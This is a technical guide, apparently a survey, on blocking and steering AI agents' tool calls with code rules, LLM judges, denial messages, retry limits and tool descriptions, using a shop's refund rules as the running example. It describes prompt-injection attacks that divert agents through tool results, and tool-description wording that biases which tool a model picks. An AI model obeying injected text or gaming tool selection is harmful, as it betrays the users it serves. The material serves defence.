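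The rule would block far too much in this shop. `lookup_order` returns the delivery note and the card number in one record, so the result gets both labels. FORGE treats each response from the model as dependent on everything in its prompt, since nobody can tell which passages influenced it. Every email after a lookup, even "your refund is on its way", would carry both labels. To make the rule usable, the developers would have to remove the card number from the result of `lookup_order`.

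Palumbo and colleagues measured this drawback on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide text in tool results to divert an agent from the user's task. They ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks in each of five rounds, with GPT-4o as the agent. In all four set-ups below, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Defence added to the repeated request | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
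|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A list of allowed tools, which a model picks from the request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Data-flow labels on the whole context | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Rules on the origin of each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The data-flow labels stopped nearly every attack, but they also blocked more than half of the ordinary work. The rules in the last row check whether the user asked for the action's effect and where its target came from, so they can allow a call even after the agent has read untrusted text. With these rules, the agent completed nearly twice as many ordinary tasks as it did with the labels, with little loss of security, but still fewer than it did with neither.

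Rules that only require an earlier step, as R3 does, can interfere much less with an agent's work. In one test, several agents searched drug labels for evidence of side effects, and each session needed a supervisor's approval before its first search. FORGE reduced unauthorised searches from 40 in 15 runs to none, and all 15 answers were still correct. The average run took 67 seconds instead of 59, because the agents had to request approval and try again.

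The order of actions can also determine whether a call is blocked. Palumbo and colleagues stop a coding agent from publishing its changes until security scans have covered every recent edit, so a scan run before the last edit doesn't count.

FORGE guarantees that a denied action never runs, provided that the facts it receives are accurate and every relevant action passes through the monitor. Blocking one tool does not block other routes to the same effect.

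### An LLM judge

Some rules depend on the meaning of a tool call's content. In Google's finance example, the agent may send quarterly results only to company addresses until the earnings release. Code can check an address, but it can't easily tell whether a paragraph reveals the results. Google's semantic governance engine, an LLM judge that is still in preview, is meant for such rules.

The judge checks a call against the operator's rules and against what the user asked for, and the call must pass both checks. The second check is on by default and works even if the operator has written no rules. In the finance example, the judge allows an email to the company's controller. It denies an email to an outside investor because of the rule, and denies a call to delete the drafts because the user never asked for that.

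The engine replaces the model's whole response with a denial message in the format used by that model's provider. An operator can write this message in advance to replace the judge's explanation, from which an attacker might learn what to avoid next time. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* also shows what the engine logs: an overall verdict, a verdict and rationale for each tool, and the number of tokens used. The sample entry records 1,859 tokens for a single permitted refund.

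The service doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which reach the application piece by piece as the model generates them. According to Google Cloud, a streamed call returns either no verdict or an error, so an operator has to turn streaming off before relying on the judge.

Verdicts may also vary because the judge is a probabilistic model, Deepti Sehrawat, an engineer at Google, told Help Net Security. She recommended using the policies alongside other controls and reviewing verdicts in a dry run first. She added that the judge bases its verdicts on the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so the operator has to put facts such as the earnings date into those instructions. This makes the judge a poor choice for R2, because it could get the paying card only from an earlier `lookup_order` result, which also contains the delivery note.

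In an example from Google Cloud's *Govern agent skills*, a rule allows a development agent to install only four named software packages, and the judge rejects a call that adds a malicious fifth. This check doesn't need a judge, because a few lines of code could compare the requested packages with the allowed ones.

### When blocking helps the agent finish its task

Blocking reduced the number of tasks completed on AgentDojo. The gains in *Reason Less, Verify More* come from the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The airline's policy is in the agent's prompt, and the tools accept any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong even though no tool had reported an error.

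The study added four checks, which it calls gates, and ran all 50 tasks five times with GPT-4o mini as the agent. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second experiment with fifteen new runs per task showed almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks it completed in all five runs rising from 8% to 26%.

The gain appeared mainly in the tasks where the gates blocked something, as it should if the gates caused it. Success in those 26 tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

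The four gates varied widely in quality. The study counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not include the blocked call, and it pooled these counts across several runs.

| Gate | What it blocks | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken rule out | 161 | 161 |
| Read before write | Changes to a record that the agent hasn't read | 90 | 70 |
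| Baggage | Wrong charges for bags, or removal of bags | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | Any change in the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. In one task, a customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate reads the booking time from the database, so agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most one of 16 for agents without them.

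The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. It was deterministic but gave the same wrong verdict each time, so anyone deploying such a check should first measure how often its blocks are right. The read-before-write gate resembles R3, and its 20 mistakes may have mattered less because the agent could satisfy it with one more lookup.

Gates didn't help on the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls. Success on eight tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be chance, although a bug in one gate also blocked some corrected attempts. On BFCL, a benchmark of function calls, a gate that checked whether calls matched the tools' definitions never triggered in 200 entries. So if `issue_refund` already rejects the wrong card, the shop gains little from a second check before the call.

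Palumbo and colleagues tested three stronger models with Datalog rules on the same two τ²-bench domains. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, which fits the same explanation. The results for GPT-5.2, the only model both studies tested on the airline tasks, are also roughly similar. It gained 10 points with the gates and 14.5 points with the Datalog rules, though the 10-point gain comes from an unreplicated test and the lower end of its error range is close to zero.

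Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored slightly lower on the airline tasks with the rules (81.0%) than without them (82.5%). The share of tasks it completed in all four attempts fell from 76% to 68%. It had the highest score of the three without rules, so there were probably fewer violations to prevent, and wrong blocks therefore had a larger effect on its overall result.

*Reason Less, Verify More* derived its gates from the same policy that the tasks test, and nobody has tried the gates on new tasks. It also didn't test whether a more forceful prompt would have achieved part of the gain. A prompt could hardly have helped with the false booking time, because the model knew the rule but had the wrong facts.

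### Code or a judge

One reason to use code rather than a judge model to block tool calls is that models are unreliable. AWS argues that developers should treat a language model as an untrusted actor and put the check somewhere the model can't influence. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports a test in which more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded, and concludes that instruction-following alone isn't a security boundary. A judge has a narrower job than an agent, but it is also a model following instructions. Code also takes less time and compute. FORGE's median time for a verdict was under a millisecond on the airline tasks, while a judge adds a model call to every proposed action.

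Google argues that some business rules are too complex or change too often to hard-code, and that fixed permissions can't show whether an allowed action is what the user wanted. The baggage gate also supports this view, since code does only what its author thought of. Defenders of code can reply that its mistakes are repeatable. A developer who finds the 40 wrong baggage blocks can correct the gate and rerun the same calls, whereas a judge may give a different verdict on the second run for no visible reason. This reply is convincing for refunds and baggage, but it doesn't help with a rule about what an email reveals, because no database field contains the answer.

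There is little direct evidence comparing model judges like Google's with rules. In the closest comparison, from the AgentDojo results, the agent completed more tasks when a model chose the allowed tools from the user's request than under the rules on each argument's origin, but about three times as many attacks succeeded. That model never judged individual calls, so the result is only weak evidence about judges that do.

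Zhang and colleagues combine the two approaches in ActGov. A language model answers narrow multiple-choice questions, such as whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted content, and code applies the rules to those answers. Before deployment, a solver searches all combinations of answers for one that would satisfy the rules and still break a stated security requirement. Finding none proves that the rules enforce the requirement, but not that the model's answers are accurate. If the model wrongly attributes an attacker's address to the user, the code will apply the rules as if the user had supplied it.

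On AgentDojo, ActGov reduced successful attacks to zero with each of four models. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to act on what it reads, attack success rates fell from 3.6–11.1% to at most 0.7%. Qwen3.6-flash completed as many ordinary AgentDyn tasks with ActGov as without it, but DeepSeek-v4-pro's completion rate fell from 76.7% to 60.0%.

These results come from rules that Zhang and colleagues had refined, with human review, on other attacks from the same benchmark. When they applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10% of the ordinary tasks. A company that generates rules from examples should therefore expect them to block much legitimate work as soon as the agent gets new tools or new kinds of request.

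The shop should implement R2, R3 and R5 in code. A judge could handle a rule such as "never promise compensation in an email", provided it can only add denials. If a denial from any source is final, a mistaken judge may block a legitimate email, but it can't allow a refund that R2 has blocked.

### When the check cannot be completed

If a check crashes, times out or loses its database connection, software that allows the action fails open, and software that denies it fails closed.

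*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes policy gates that can fail open. NovaFabric records agent runs and uses the gates for operations such as promoting a component to production. The gates depend on a separate program, Open Policy Agent. If it isn't installed, NovaFabric logs a warning and substitutes an engine that allows every request. This keeps the tool usable on a developer's laptop, but on a production server it would switch off the policy while everything appeared to work. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tells regulated users to treat the warning as a configuration error.

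NovaFabric makes one exception by blocking a single person from promoting something directly to production while the program is missing, because an "allow" from the substitute engine doesn't mean that any rule approved the request. Other systems could use the same distinction for their most dangerous actions.

The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* also fail open. If a gate crashes, the software records the error and runs the call, so that a bug in a gate can't block legitimate work. That is reasonable in an experiment on simulated bookings. Google's sample configuration instead sets `failOpen` to false, so the gateway denies traffic if it can't reach the judge.

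The shop can choose whether each rule fails open or closed by comparing the harm of a violation with the harm of an outage. The Cedar version of R2 fails closed if the payment database is down, because `payingCard` is missing and the rule forbids the refund. Customers wait until the database returns, which is better than paying the wrong person. A rule about offering replacements could fail open.

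Neither setting helps if the check never starts. Google's gateway sends a model's response to the judge only if the web address of the request matches a pattern in the configuration. If the developers switch to a provider whose address doesn't match, the engine produces no verdict. After every change to the configuration, the shop can test the block by attempting a harmless call that the rules must deny, such as a refund on a dummy order to the wrong card.

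## Returning feedback or correcting the call

A block protects the shop's money, but it leaves the customer waiting and the agent without a result. The agent's next step depends largely on what the software sends back.

Suppose a customer asks the shop to refund a $180 coffee grinder to a new card. The agent has already looked up the order and proposes `issue_refund` with the new card, so the call violates only R2. The software can respond in four ways.

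| Response | What the agent sees | What it can do next | What happens to the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the run | Nothing, because the loop has stopped | Nothing | It waits for a person or a new session |
| Bare error | "The call was not executed" | Guess: repeat the call, try another tool or give up | The agent may propose the wrong card again |
| Broken rule and a hint | "Not executed. Refunds go only to the card that paid" | Propose the right card, or explain the rule to the customer | It reaches the original card after another model call |
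| Replacement | The result of a refund to the original card | Carry on | It goes at once to a card the customer didn't ask for |

If the run continues after a denied call, that call still needs a tool result. In *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), the enforcement software writes a synthetic result that contains the denial. In their example, Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, and the agent reads a transaction note in which an attacker, Eve, tells it to pay her. The software denies the payment to Eve and returns a warning that the recipient doesn't match the request. The agent then proposes paying Bob, and that call passes. Fixed rules decide every call, so the warning can help the agent choose a better call but can't change a verdict.

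### LEANGUARD: a bare denial against a reason

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested whether the reason makes a difference. They wrote their rules in Lean 4, a programming language in which developers can also prove theorems about their code. A rule can permit a call, add a requirement or forbid the call outright. LEANGUARD allows a call only if

- at least one permit covers it,
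- it meets every requirement that applies,
- no applicable rule forbids it, and
- every check finishes without an error.

Rules can refer to the session's history. They can require that a condition was true at least once before (as R3 does), at the previous relevant event, or continuously since some earlier event. LEANGUARD takes the facts from the database and its own record of the session, so a claim in a tool result that the customer has agreed has no effect.

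Sankar and colleagues proved that the program that evaluates the rules always agrees with a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean. The proof excludes a class of bugs in the evaluator. It doesn't show that the rules match the company's written policy, because a language model drafted the rules and people corrected the drafts by hand.

The experiment used 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench and five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted each task once without a guard, once with a guard that gave bare denials, and once with a guard whose denials named the failed rules and gave a hint. Without the guard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number is probably higher, because nobody could check afterwards whether the simulated customers had consented. With the guard, the agents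 executed no forbidden calls, which is guaranteed if the guard runs only the calls it allows.

The effect on completed tasks was less clear.

| Model | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
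| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Bare denials lowered the overall success rate by 3.8 points, which is unlikely to be chance. Denials with feedback lowered it by 1.8 points, which could be chance, as could the difference between the two kinds of denial (p = 0.13). The largest model did worse with feedback than with bare denials. But in 35 of the 43 tasks it solved only with bare denials, the run with feedback had no denials, so the runs differed for other reasons, such as what the simulated customer said.

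The average also combines different results across domains. With feedback, success on retail tasks, the shop's own line of work, fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, while success on airline and telecom tasks rose slightly. A separate test of Qwen3.5-4B, with four runs per task, showed a similar retail loss. One retail rule was stricter than the benchmark's policy, and agents broke it 158 times, which may explain part of the retail loss.

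The agents' behavior immediately after a denial is better evidence for giving reasons. They repeated the identical call after 30% of denials without feedback and 22% of denials with it. Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 with feedback. Agents met the missing requirement and then completed the action for 48 of 526 denied actions with feedback, compared with 34 of 620 without (p = 0.02).

So even when given a reason, the agents recovered fewer than one denied action in ten. Many of the rest had no version that the policy would allow. Of the 1,613 policy denials in both arms, 344 were for actions that the agent had already completed or that the policy never allowed. In another 534, the agent needed a different tool from its own set, mostly because it had called tools on the customer's phone.

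Feedback can't help an agent complete a task if the policy permits no way to do it. Sankar and colleagues tested agents on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, giving them read-only access and feedback on every denial. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Many of the ordinary tasks required a write that nobody in the experiment could authorise.

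A badly written rule has the same effect. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into checks, produced a draft rule that blocked every action until the agent had authenticated the customer, including the two lookups that perform the authentication. The compiler's repair step caught the error. Otherwise, the agent could have read the reason for each denial but would have been unable to authenticate the customer.

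### Sapien: return the denial to the agent or the user

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns denials to the agent because sending them to the user would make the user enforce the policy. Before each task, a language model turns the user's request into a policy without reading any outside content. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the invoices first, then allows a payment only to Acme and only for the amount on the invoice. If a call is denied, the message names the argument and the check it failed, and includes the check's source code.

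Some of these denials are mistakes, because the model writes the policy before anyone has seen the data. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". A denial message lets the agent look for another acceptable way to do the task. If an attacker has diverted the agent, the message may also bring it back to the user's task.

The results depend on whether such a route exists. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks in realistic software, Sapien blocked 233 actions by Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the agent resolved 84% of the blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, the agent made an allowed call after only 17 of 54 denials, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a denial failed. Most of those denials blocked the one write the task required, such as changing the amount of a scheduled payment, so the agent repeated the call or gave up.

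Denials on AgentDojo were rare, so agents completed only one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than without a policy, depending on the model. On the full Toolathlon suite, the success rate stayed within 4% of the rate without a policy. Each blocked action there added about 7 to 11 seconds because the model had to propose another.

In exchange, Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks in AgentDojo and 65% in the full Toolathlon suite, where a simple list of allowed tools ruled out 32%. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, then checked whether any sequence of allowed calls would achieve the attacker's goal. The security results therefore don't depend on how the agent responds to feedback.

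The AgentDojo failures suggest that leaving the user out doesn't always work. A person could have said at once that "London Luxury" was the right hotel. It seems sensible to send the first denial to the agent and involve a person if the agent can't resolve it.

### A gate that eventually lets the call through

*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which also returns feedback but doesn't force the agent to follow it. JevAct checks data-changing calls and hand-offs, in which the agent transfers the customer to a person or says that nothing more can be done. Ordinary code tests facts in the tool records. Questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for a cancellation, go to Kev, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. An answer counts as "no" only if Kev's probability for "yes" is 5% or less.

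If a check flags a proposal, the software discards the proposal and asks the model again with feedback attached. The feedback appears only in that request, so old criticisms don't accumulate in the prompt. The agent gets two revisions for a write and one for a hand-off. The software runs the last revision without checking it.

Under this design, an agent that proposed the wrong card three times would pay the refund to that card on the third attempt. JevAct's feedback may make violations rarer, but R2 would also need a block that never expires.

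The study compared each agent with and without JevAct and counted the tasks it solved in all three of its runs.

| Benchmark | Agents that improved | Change in tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Telecom | 8 of 8 | +6 to +41 points |
| τ²-bench Airline | 4 of 6 | −4 to +10 points |
| BFCL | 9 of 9 | +0.1 to +9.6 points |

Telecom agents often give up too early, so the feedback lists the troubleshooting steps they haven't tried. Unlike a block, a message can prompt the agent to do more work. The result is less secure than eight improvements out of eight suggests, because the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer (−1.8 points, 95% interval from −7.9 to +4.4).

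Agents may also benefit from any second attempt, whatever the feedback contains. The study tested this on the airline tasks by flagging every write once without checking it. For GPT-4.1, this placebo raised the share of tasks solved every time only from 26% to 28%, while the full gate raised it to 40%. For gpt-oss-120b, the placebo did as well as the gate, raising the share from 32% to 42%. A developer testing whether a denial message works should therefore also test a version that only asks the agent to look again.

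In a single-run test with GPT-4.1, the code checks alone reached 68% success, compared with 72% for the full gate and 50% without it. Neither part of the gate covers every error. Of 101 incorrect writes in a labelled set, 42 violated none of the compiled questions, because the questions describe the airline's policy and not the customer's request.

### Correcting a draft before the tool call

A check can send work back before the agent proposes a call. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, supports this through Agent Control, an open-source framework from Galileo. Agent Control's "steer" action returns the model's output with an instruction and asks for another attempt, while its "deny" action raises an error and stops execution.

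In the demonstration, a bank's agent emails monthly account summaries:

1. The agent looks up John's account and receives the full account number and a balance of $45,234.56.
2. It drafts an email that contains both.
3. A steer rule finds the account number in the draft and returns an instruction to show only the last four digits and round the amounts.
4. The agent writes a new draft with "****9012" and "approximately $45K".
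5. The agent calls the sending tool, and two deny rules search the email for credentials and internal data. They find none, and the email goes out.

The steer rule can inspect a draft only because the system prompt tells the agent to write one first. A model might skip that step or put different text into the call. The deny rules check for other things, so they might not catch an unmasked account number. If the shop used this method for card numbers in emails, it should run the same search on the arguments of `send_email` and block the call if they still contain a full number.

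Steering works well for text, where the model has to rewrite a sentence and many versions would be acceptable. For a refund, code can often determine the right card, amount or order number itself.

### Replacing the call

Sankar and colleagues measured how often code can correct a denied call. Their search tries up to 32 edits to the call in order of preference, such as switching to another payment method or another bill. It returns the first edit that meets a written condition meant to preserve the user's intent and for which Lean can prove that the policy allows the new call. For example, if an account has spent 60 of its 100 units and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search can reduce the 70 to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount.

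Wrong argument values caused 252 of the 1,613 denials. The search found a proven repair for 88 of those 252, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Sixty-four of the repairs sent a refund to the order's original payment method, the correction R2 needs. The search repaired all but one of the 65 returns denied for their arguments.

The search ran on recorded sessions, so no agent received a repair. In 22 cases the agent later made the repaired call itself, and it completed 16 of those tasks, compared with 7 of the other 66. This is encouraging but weak evidence that repairs would help, because an agent that can find the fix may also be better at the rest of the task.

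A proof that the policy allows a call doesn't show that the customer wants it. Eighteen of the repairs charged a flight change to the customer's card instead of using a travel certificate. The airline's policy permits this, but the customer expected the certificate to cover the change. If the software corrected the call without notifying the agent, the agent would tell her that the certificate had been used, and she would discover the charge on her card statement.

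The coffee grinder refund could go wrong in the same way, because the model's history would contain its own call with the new card, followed by a success message. When the $180 doesn't arrive on that card, the customer complains, and a staff member who reads the transcript sees a successful refund to the new card and may issue a second one. The customer may also have asked for the new card because the old account is closed, in which case the rewritten refund complies with R2 but doesn't reach the customer.

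The shop can prevent the misunderstanding by having the tool result describe the call that ran: "Refunded $180 to the card that paid for the order. The card you supplied was not used." The log should contain both the original call and the rewritten one. This applies wherever software can rewrite arguments, as Claude Code's hooks can.

Reporting the change afterwards isn't enough if the customer had to agree to it. In LEANGUARD, a confirmation covers only the exact action and arguments that the customer saw, and the agent can use it only once, so it can't authorise a rewritten call. The shop could follow the same principle by rewriting only details that no customer would care about, such as the format of a date. If the correction would change the card, amount or product, the shop should refuse the call and return the reason so that the agent can ask the customer. On that view, a refusal is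 also the better way to enforce R2. It takes one more model call, but the customer learns about the original card before the money moves.

### What to put in a denial message

The denial message should first make clear that the call didn't run. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) studies the harder case of a timeout, where the tool may have acted and a retry could pay a customer twice. After a denial, the tool has definitely not acted, but the agent can only know this if the message doesn't look like a technical fault.

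It should then name the rule and say what would satisfy it. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes software that returns the failed constraint, advice specific to that policy, and the data from which the agent should take the arguments. It checks the revised call again before running it. For R2, the shop could write:

```
Not executed: issue_refund. No money has moved.
Rule: refunds go only to the card that paid for the order.
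Next: use the card in the order record. If the customer no
longer has that card, say that a member of staff will help.
```

The message points to the order record without repeating the card number, which would otherwise enter the conversation again and might end up in a reply.

Small differences in wording can affect an agent's choices. Liu and colleagues gave agents a valid idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice, and a second, useless key. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the useless key was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

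An instruction to stop may also make agents stop too early. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) tested messages about tool faults such as rate limits. One detailed version told agents to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. Whenever this version did worse than a neutral message, the agent had made no further tool calls, although six tools were still available. The instruction or another part of the message may have caused this.

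The shop should assume that the customer will hear whatever the message contains. In a case from *NOMOS*, a customer confirmed a flight booking, the call failed because of a formatting error, and the agent silently tried again. The software blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. The agent then told the customer that an automated policy gate had blocked the booking, and quoted the rule's internal code in its summary for the human agent who took over.

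Disclosing the rule does no harm for R2, since the customer gains nothing by knowing it. A check that uses trusted facts doesn't need to be secret. Sapien's messages even include source code, and Tiffany and colleagues searched for attacks with an adversarial agent that had the whole policy.

For other rules, the denial message should withhold some details. If it reveals R1's $500 threshold, a customer may try to split the refund into smaller ones. If it states *Agentao*'s confidence threshold, the model could simply write a value that meets it. When an LLM judge denies a call, a fixed message like the one Google Cloud lets operators write is safer than the judge's own explanation. The message also shouldn't quote the delivery note or email that led to the denial, because text from an attacker would then reach the model again inside an official notice.

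### Retry limits

Without a limit on retries, an agent can keep proposing a call that will never pass. In the Toolathlon experiments, agents restricted to a list of allowed tools sometimes retried up to a cap of 200 attempts because the list omitted a tool they treated as necessary.

Repeated attempts at a forbidden call weaken a rule enforced by an LLM judge, whereas with a deterministic check, repeating the same call only wastes time and money. If the judge wrongly accepts the call with probability p on each attempt, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 5%, that is about 14% for three attempts and 40% for ten. Real mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, but the judge may still make a new one each time the agent rewords its call.

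Claude Code's auto mode has limits of this kind. A model checks each action before it runs, which Anthropic describes as a substitute for a human reviewer. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, three denials in a row or 20 in a session pause this mode, and the software goes back to asking the user about each action. If no user is present, repeated blocks abort the session. JevAct has a much lower limit but lets the next call run after reaching it, which is acceptable for a forgotten troubleshooting step but not for a payment.

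A single counter for all denials can stop an agent that is making progress. A refund may first fail R3 because the agent hasn't looked up the order, then fail R2 because of the card, and succeed on the third attempt. The shop could instead allow two denials under the same rule for the same order, with a higher limit for the whole session. Since the agent in Sapien's Toolathlon test resolved most blocks within one retry, the two-denial limit would probably stop few refunds that the agent could still have corrected. Once the agent reaches that limit, the refund stays blocked and a member of staff takes over, using the log of what the agent tried.

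## Adding guidance to prompts and tool descriptions

A denial comes after the model has proposed the wrong tool call, so correcting it takes another model call, even if the denial message is well written. Guidance reaches the model before it proposes a call, so its first attempt is more likely to be right.

The software can add a procedure (a playbook) to the system prompt when a customer's request matches it, insert a message during the run, or change a tool's description.

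| | Playbook | Message during the run | Changed tool description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The request matches a keyword or phrase | An event, such as a new message from the customer | The software prepares the tool list |
| Where the text goes | The system prompt | The conversation, just before the model's next response | The tool's definition |
| How long it stays | Until the software stops adding it | One response, or the rest of the conversation | Usually one session |
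| What it costs | Its length, in every model call while it stays | Its length, plus any check that writes it | Its length, in every model call |

The application resends the whole prompt with each model call, so a 300-token playbook adds 3,600 tokens to a conversation with 12 calls.

### Playbooks

A playbook in CUGA is a short document with instructions for one kind of request. It can also list the steps in order, with the expected result and tool limits for each. In the demonstration by Shlomov and colleagues, a member of a health insurance plan asks for nearby primary care doctors. The playbook's steps are to retrieve the member's coverage, translate "primary care" into the insurer's internal code, and only then search for doctors.

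For R3, the shop could write:

```
Refunds
1. Get the order number from the customer.
2. Call lookup_order and read the delivery date.
3. If the record has no delivery date, do not propose a refund.
   Tell the customer that a member of staff will take over.
4. Otherwise, propose issue_refund for the same order.
```

Step 3 covers parcels that never arrived. R3 blocks a refund until `lookup_order` has returned a delivery date. A lost parcel has no delivery date, so without this step the agent might keep proposing a refund that R3 will always block.

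A shop with 40 procedures needs only one or two of them in any conversation, so adding each one only when its trigger fires keeps the prompt short. But if a trigger fails to fire, the prompt lacks the procedure the model needs. The keyword "refund" misses "it arrived in pieces and I want my money back", and it fires on "thanks for the refund". With R3's block in place, a missed trigger leads to one denied call and a false one adds a few hundred tokens, so the shop should choose a trigger that fires too often rather than one that misses cases.

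The opposite is true of a playbook that tells the agent to decline something. If it fires on the wrong request, the agent turns away a customer it could have helped. This is in effect a false denial, but it won't appear among the log's denials because no rule denied anything.

The software also has to test the triggers on later messages, because a customer who first asks where a parcel is may then request a refund.

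### Changing a tool's description

Guidance in a tool's description doesn't depend on guessing what the customer wants, because the model receives it whenever it can call the tool. That suits R3, which concerns a single tool:

```
issue_refund: Refunds an order to the card that paid for it.
Before calling this tool, call lookup_order for the same order
and read the delivery date. The software refuses refunds
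without that lookup.
```

The shop may want this text for its support agent but not for an internal assistant that uses the same tool. An application often keeps one set of tool definitions in memory for all sessions, so an edit to that set affects everyone. CUGA avoids this by making a deep copy of the definitions and editing the copy:

```python
session_tools = copy.deepcopy(TOOLS)
session_tools["issue_refund"]["description"] += R3_TEXT
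```

A deep copy duplicates everything inside the definition, including the nested description of each argument. A shallow copy shares those nested parts with the original, so changing an argument's description would still affect other sessions. If developers don't copy the definition at all, each new session appends the text again, and after 100 sessions the description contains it 100 times. Developers can check for this by running one session and confirming that the shared definitions haven't changed.

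If a tool comes from another company's server, the shop can't edit the tool's description there, but it can substitute its own before the model receives the list of tools. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a router that does this. It stores alternative descriptions in a database and loads either the original or an alternative, depending on a setting.

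### How descriptions affect the choice of tool

Small edits to a tool's description can strongly affect whether a model chooses it. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered models two tools that did the same thing, but added a sentence to the description of one. The most effective sentence combined a claim that the tool was the best for the purpose with a request to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78% of cases and the original in 11%. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, showed a similar preference.

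The claim had no basis, since the tools were identical. A supplier could add the same sentence to its own tool's description, so the shop should review outside descriptions as carefully as its own prompts. If the shop stores its own copy of the reviewed text, a supplier can't change it later without notice.

A tool's parameters may influence whether a model chooses it more than its description does. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five models on common tasks such as sending an email, changing one part of the tool definition at a time. Changes to the parameters had the largest and most consistent effect. When an email tool's `to` parameter was renamed `recipient_id`, the models chose that tool over an otherwise identical tool that kept the original name in only 1–10% of trials. With the name `receiver`, the share was 35–51%. This is probably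 because `recipient_id` suggests an internal number, while the requests contained email addresses. The drop disappeared when both tools explained the parameter in the same words.

The models also tended to prefer tools with separate parameters, such as `owner` and `repo`, to tools that grouped them into one object. In 21 of 30 comparisons, they chose a tool more often when its description explained the parameters, and the other nine were inconclusive. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) similarly reports that models chose a tool server with standard-compliant descriptions 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%.

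The order in which tools are listed can matter more than all of this. When two tools for placing orders differed only in a name, all five models that Li and colleagues tested picked the first one in at least 92% of trials. To control for this, *BiasBusters* (2025) runs each query five times and rotates the list each time. Anyone comparing two versions of a description should rotate the list too, or the result may reflect only the position.

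A difference in function can outweigh the order of the tools. When a request asked for a copy to a second recipient and only one tool had a `cc` field, all five models chose that tool every time. But when that tool also used the name `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it in only 53–67% of trials, even though the other tool couldn't fulfill the request.

These experiments are limited evidence about R3 because they measured how models choose between competing tools in a single step. `issue_refund` has no competing tool, and R3 requires the model to call another tool before it.

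Hasan and colleagues examined the descriptions of 856 tools and found at least one defect in 97% of them. About 90% didn't state the tool's limitations. The researchers then had a model fill in the missing parts and ran agents on whole tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks. Success rose in 13 of 24 combinations of model and task area and fell in four. The paper gives the median gain as 5.85 percentage points, but the median of the 23 changes it lists is only 2.6 points. The number of steps rose by 67%.

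For three of the four models, the results with the original descriptions came from an earlier study that used a different web-search server, so some of the change may have other causes. The fourth model, which was tested with both sets of descriptions, improved in four areas and got worse in none. Fuller descriptions probably help on balance, but a developer can't assume that a longer description will improve a particular tool.

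### CUGA's benchmark results

Shlomov and colleagues tested CUGA with and without its policies on two benchmarks. OAK has 27 customer-care tasks from health insurance, and BPO has 26 back-office tasks, many of them questions about recruitment data.

| Benchmark | Model | Success without policies | Success with policies | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAK | GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 100% | 26,200 | 40,000 |
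| OAK | GPT-4.1 | 70% | 96% | 28,200 | 44,000 |
| OAK | Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% | 96% | 44,000 | 85,000 |
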